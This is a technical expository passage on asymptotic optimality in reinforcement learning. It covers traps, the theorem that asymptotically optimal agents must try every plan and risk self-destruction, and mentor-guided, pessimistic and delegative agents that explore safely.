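*Causal Bandits* (2024) finds a similar trade-off for agents that try to exploit a favorable causal structure. One regret guarantee, $R_1$, applies if the problem has that structure, and another, $R_2$, applies to all problems. Up to logarithmic factors, an algorithm can achieve any pair whose product is at least the number of actions times the number of steps, as long as neither guarantee is below the minimum possible for its class of problems. With 100 actions and 10,000 steps, for example, reducing $R_1$ from 1,000 to 500 raises $R_2$ from 1,000 to 2,000.

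An agent can favor one arm without changing how fast its regret grows in a fixed problem. Lattimore gives a version of UCB that can, for instance, have worst-case regret guarantees of about $m^{1/4}$ for one arm and $m^{3/4}$ for the other, apart from a factor of $\sqrt{\ln m}$. In every fixed problem, its regret eventually has the same logarithmic order as ordinary UCB's. This is because the difference between the arms' average rewards stays the same as $m$ grows, so the agent eventually has enough data to detect it, even if it began by favoring the wrong arm.

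## What long-run optimality permits and what it costs

An agent that favors the wrong arm of a bandit can always switch, because no pull affects the rewards available later. In other environments, some mistakes are permanent. Asymptotic optimality requires an agent to eventually do as well as an informed agent would if it took over from the same history. In these environments, some disastrous agents meet this requirement, while some prudent ones do not.

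### Optimal inside a trap

Suppose a machine gives an agent a reward of 1 at every step until the agent presses the machine's off switch, and 0 forever after. An agent that knows this and presses the switch at step 1,000 is still strongly asymptotically optimal, because its gap is 0 from step 1,001 onwards, as it is for an agent that has gone through the wrong door in the two-door problem. By this criterion, the agent is no worse than one that never presses the switch.

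Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged the problem when they defined the criterion, and thought learning algorithms could not avoid it wherever an agent can enter a state it cannot leave. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, points out a similar loophole in one definition of regret for tasks divided into episodes. That definition compares the agent in each episode with an optimal policy that takes over from the agent at the start. An agent that falls into a trap in the third episode therefore has no regret from the fourth onwards.

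An agent can also behave badly for any finite time and still meet the criterion, even without traps. Suppose an agent could earn 1 at every step, but earns nothing for 100 steps and acts perfectly from then on. At $\gamma=0.9$, its value at the first step is $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003, compared with 1 for an optimal agent. It is still strongly asymptotically optimal, because the definition of value rescales the remaining discount weight to 1 at every step, so a gap from the optimal value at step 101 counts as much as one at step 1.

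Leike recognized this tension between discounting, which favors the present, and a criterion that concerns only the limit. He would have preferred finite guarantees, such as regret bounds, but these are impossible in general environments without further assumptions.

### A button with an unknown effect

To see what the criterion requires, suppose an agent receives a reward of 0.5 at every step and can press a button once. In environment A, pressing the button leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever, and in environment B it leads to a reward of 0 forever. The agent can't tell which environment it is in until it presses the button.

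As with the untried door, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in both environments, even weakly, must eventually press the button with probability 1 in A. Because the agent can't tell A from B, it also presses the button with probability 1 in B. This is true however implausible A is, because the agent must be asymptotically optimal in each environment separately.

Leike concluded in 2016 that, in general, an agent must explore every trap to be asymptotically optimal, since any trap might hide a large reward. An agent therefore either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who designed Inq, later proved a precise version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*.

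### Why the agent must try everything

Their proof relies on what they call the No Heaven assumption. In the true environment $\mu$, no course of action brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to 1 in the long run:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_t)<1\quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

The environment may still give a reward of 1 infinitely often. If the rewards alternate between 1 and 0, for example, the value at $\gamma=0.9$ never exceeds 0.53.

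Here, a plan is any deterministic policy that a program can compute, and a context is any set of histories that a program can recognize, such as those in which the last reward was 0. By the "Try Everything" lemma, for every plan, every number of steps $m$ and every context that occurs infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, infinitely often start the plan in that context and follow it for $m$ steps in a row.

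To see why, suppose the plan takes three steps and the agent completes it only five times. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\mu$ until the agent is about to complete the plan for the sixth time. The last action of that attempt brings a reward of 1, and so does every action after it. If $\mu$ is computable, so is $\nu$, because a program for $\nu$ needs only $\mu$, the plan, the context and a counter. The agent must therefore be strongly optimal in $\nu$ as well.

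Suppose that after the fifth completion the agent infinitely often takes the first two steps of the plan and then does something else. It never reaches the treasure, so its experience in $\nu$ is the same as in $\mu$. By the No Heaven assumption, its value eventually stays below some number less than 1, say 0.8. But whenever it is one action short of finishing the plan, an informed agent in the same position could take that action and have value 1. The agent's value in $\nu$ is therefore at least 0.2 below optimal infinitely often. This contradicts strong optimality, so the agent can stop one action short only finitely often.

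We can now build up from short plans to long ones. The first step of any plan is itself a one-step plan, and the agent is one action short of completing it whenever the context occurs. Since the context occurs infinitely often, the agent cannot stop after any finite number of completions, so it takes that first step infinitely often. Each time, it is then one action short of completing the first two steps, so by the same argument it completes those infinitely often too, and so on for plans of any length.

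A weakly optimal agent can still make rare mistakes, so the corresponding lemma covers only contexts that occupy a lasting positive fraction of its time. If a context occurs only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, a weakly optimal agent with geometric discounting may refuse the plan every time.

### Destruction or incapacity

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable opportunities to cause it. More exactly, there must be a plan, a context that occurs infinitely often, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon>0$ such that, every time the context occurs, following the plan for the next $k$ steps causes the event with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, the event has become inaccessible.

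By the main theorem, if the true environment satisfies the No Heaven assumption and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. If an event stays accessible, the agent infinitely often carries out the plan that can cause it. If each attempt has at least an $\varepsilon=0.01$ chance of causing the event, the chance that it has not happened after 1,000 attempts is at most $0.99^{1000}$, about 0.00004, and this tends to zero as the attempts continue. For weakly optimal agents, the event either happens or stops being accessible in contexts that occupy a positive fraction of the time.

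The agent's own destruction is one such event. The theorem holds however we define destruction, for example as all later rewards being 0, or as the agent's actions no longer affecting what it observes. If the agent's destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens, Cohen, Catt and Hutter call the agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its capacity before it could no longer destroy itself, since even a pen gives a person the means.

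### Which assumptions carry the result

The proof depends on the No Heaven assumption. If the room with the button gave a reward of 1 at every step, no environment could offer more, and the agent would lose nothing by leaving the button alone. If a designer tried to keep an agent safe by promising it maximal reward forever, and the agent stopped exploring for this reason, its policy would in effect be frozen. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also report that the known asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, try everything even if they could get maximal reward forever.

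The danger depends less on how broad the class is than on whether it contains an environment where the dangerous action is rewarded. The proof uses an environment built for each plan and each number of attempts, and a narrower class may not contain these environments. For example, an agent that knows the rewards behind its doors never change has to try each door only once. But a single attempt can destroy it, as the button example shows with a class of just two environments.

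The danger must also stay above some minimum level. Suppose the agent gradually protects itself, so that its $n$th risky attempt destroys it with probability at most $1/(n+1)^2$. It then has at least an even chance of surviving infinitely many attempts. If no other plan is more dangerous, destruction has become inaccessible in the theorem's sense, but calling the agent "incapacitated" would be misleading because it has only become safer. The paper acknowledges that an event can become inaccessible without the agent really being incapacitated.

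Finally, the theorem does not imply that every asymptotically optimal agent will soon come to harm. An agent could press the button with probability $1/(t+1000)$ at each step $t$ until it has done so. This agent is strongly optimal in both environments, and the probability that it is still in the room after $n$ steps is $1000/(n+1000)$. That is 91% after 100 steps, 50% after 1,000 and 0.1% after a million. Replacing 1,000 with a billion would make a press unlikely within any practical lifetime. As with the untried door, postponing the danger also postpones any benefit. The theorem is still a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a goal for an agent that runs forever.

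### Letting a mentor explore

One response is to let someone who knows the dangers choose the exploratory actions. Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee, which resembles Inq but explores by deferring to a mentor. It learns about both the environment and the mentor's policy, and it defers more often when it expects to gain more information from deferring. When it does not defer, it maximizes expected reward under its current beliefs.

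Mentee's guarantee requires a bounded horizon and finite-entropy priors that include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy. Under these conditions, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor tends to zero, and in the limit its value is at least that of the mentor's policy. Mentee may do better than the mentor, but it need not be asymptotically optimal. If the mentor never presses the button, Mentee can meet its guarantee without ever learning what the button does.

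The guarantee also has the same loophole as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's history. Suppose Mentee gives environment A a weight of 0.9. When it acts on its own beliefs, it presses the button, and if it is in B, it ends up in the trap. A mentor who took over at that point would also earn nothing, so Mentee still meets its guarantee. The paper acknowledges that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that faulty generalization could destroy Mentee when it acts on its own judgment.

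Cohen, Catt and Hutter tested Mentee in simulated 10-by-10 grids with reward dispensers and traps. An agent that entered a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 simulations, Mentee earned more reward than its mentor, Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, while deferring to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other agents had no mentor and explored until they fell into traps, so the comparison mainly measures the benefit of the mentor's knowledge.

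### Pessimism

Mentee can still destroy itself when it acts on its own beliefs. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this danger with an agent that plans for the worst plausible environment. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the environments by posterior weight and keep the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$.
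2. Find each policy's lowest value in these environments, and choose the policy for which this value is highest. Call this the pessimistic value.
3. Draw an environment and a model of the mentor at random from the posterior, and calculate the value of the mentor's policy there. Defer to the mentor if this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random positive amount, or if the pessimistic value is 0.
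4. Otherwise, follow the chosen policy.

Let A have weight 0.9 and B weight 0.1. With $\beta=0.95$ the agent keeps both environments, so pressing the button has a worst-case value of 0 and the agent stays in the room. With $\beta=0.85$ it keeps only A and presses the button.

Like Mentee, this agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor from its own history, while its probability of deferring tends to zero. It also has a safety guarantee. Let $E$ be an event that has never happened, and let $\mu_E$ be an environment that behaves like the true one until $E$ happens and then gives reward 0 forever. If the agent's class contains $\mu_E$, the probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time without the mentor is at most

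$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the prior weight of $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure that the class contains such environments by including every environment within certain limits on computing time and memory. The theorem then covers every event that a program can recognize within related limits.

The proof uses the same mechanism as a dogmatic prior, but here it prevents the agent from causing $E$. Until $E$ happens, $\mu_E$ and the true environment give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio of their weights cannot change. The true environment's weight is unlikely ever to fall far below its initial level, so the same holds for $\mu_E$ until $E$ happens. If $\beta$ is high enough, $\mu_E$ therefore probably stays among the environments the agent considers, and causing $E$ has a worst-case value of 0. The agent chooses an action with a positive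 worst-case value or, if there is none, asks the mentor.

The designer doesn't have to describe $E$ or even be able to recognize it. If the mentor would never cause a certain catastrophe, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't either. But the bound may require extreme pessimism. If $\mu_E$ has weight 0.001, limiting the risk to 1% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999. If its weight is $2^{-1000}$, $\beta$ must be within about $10^{-303}$ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, which can raise the weight of the true environment and therefore that of $\mu_E$. The weight of $\mu_E$ will still be small if the catastrophe is complicated to describe.

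The theorem applies to beneficial events as well as harmful ones, so the same caution can prevent a valuable discovery. The agent can still improve on its mentor in familiar ways. Suppose the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 1/2. For every $\beta$, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. Computing the agent's policy is feasible only for very simple classes of environments.

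### Delegating to an advisor

An agent cannot achieve low regret in environments with traps without help. Kosoy achieves it in Markov decision processes by letting the agent delegate any action to an advisor. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that in every state it avoids actions that reduce the value attainable in the long run and takes an optimal action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon>0$.

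The agent periodically draws a hypothesis about the environment and the advisor from its posterior and follows the policy that is optimal under that hypothesis. It discards hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold. It takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, and otherwise delegates to the advisor.

In the room with the button, suppose the advisor presses with probability 0.1 in A and never in B. When the agent draws A, it wants to press, but a sane advisor would never press in B, so the agent delegates. The advisor soon presses if the environment is A, and each delegation without a press makes A less likely. If the two environments start with equal weight, A's weight falls below 1% after 44 delegations without a press, and the agent can discard it. Even in A, the advisor has a 1% chance of not pressing by then, so the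 agent might wrongly discard the better environment.

Kosoy measures regret from the first step, as the discounted value lost relative to the best policy, so the loss from falling into a trap counts in full. Her bound on regret shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, while the number of delegations grows roughly as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. If $1-\gamma$ falls from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$, the effective horizon becomes 10,000 times as long, the bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold.

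The theorem covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the designer has to tune the algorithm to the discount factor. The bound on regret grows at least as fast as $N^{1.5}$ for $N$ hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses, this factor is 1,000, so the bound is uninformative until $1-\gamma$ is below $10^{-12}$, ignoring constants.

### Assuming recoverability or relying on a prior

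If the agent has no mentor or advisor, a designer can restrict the class to recoverable environments, where the effect of early mistakes on later value fades. The objections to asymptotic optimality are then much weaker, because testing an unlikely possibility does no lasting harm and, under suitable discounting, an agent that is asymptotically optimal in mean also has sublinear regret.

But an agent may still face dangerous environments even if the class excludes them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* compares the assumption that mistakes can be undone with the common assumption that noise is normally distributed. An algorithm that assumes normal noise often performs only slightly worse when the noise is different, whereas one that assumes it can undo mistakes may fail catastrophically when it can't. The paper suggests that parents partly solve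 this problem for children by keeping their surroundings safe to explore, so that a child may break an arm but not its neck.

The remaining option is to give up asymptotic optimality and have the agent use a prior to decide what is worth testing. A Bayes-optimal agent presses the button only if A's weight exceeds 0.5. Greater patience lowers the threshold for trying a door that the agent can leave again, but not for pressing the button, because the agent cannot use what it learns from a bad press. The agent's safety therefore depends on its prior. With a weight of 0.9 on A, it presses at once and is trapped if it is in B.

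The following table compares the long-run results in the room with the button:

| Agent | Value in A | Value in B |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotically optimal, without a mentor | 1 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal, A has weight 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Bayes-optimal, A has weight 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic with $\beta=0.95$, A has weight 0.9, mentor never presses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delegative, with the sane advisor described above | 1, with probability about 0.99 | 0.5 |

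Only the delegative agent does well in both environments, because its advisor already knows which one it is in.

### An objective criterion and its danger

Leike argued for asymptotic optimality as the only criterion he had examined that is both objective and non-trivial in general environments. Its definition refers to no prior, and only some policies achieve it. By contrast, in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, Bayes optimality depends on the prior, and sublinear regret is unattainable without recoverability. Leike still advised taking asymptotic optimality "with a grain of salt" because of traps.

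Cohen, Catt and Hutter do not dispute this comparison, but they object that the criterion is undesirable for an agent that can destroy itself. The danger comes from the objectivity that Leike values. Without a prior, an agent has no grounds for dismissing the possibility that a lethal-looking action leads to treasure, so it has to try the action. To leave some possibilities untested, it needs either a prior that makes them unlikely enough or guidance from someone who already knows more.

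One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but an asymptotically optimal child would eventually have jumped, in case he was missing a great opportunity.

A guarantee that the agent will match a mentor is also objective, in that it doesn't depend on the prior's exact weights, but it is weak if the mentor performs poorly. Cohen, Catt and Hutter knew of no stronger guarantee for general computable environments that doesn't lead to the agent being destroyed or incapacitated, and they proposed looking for one.
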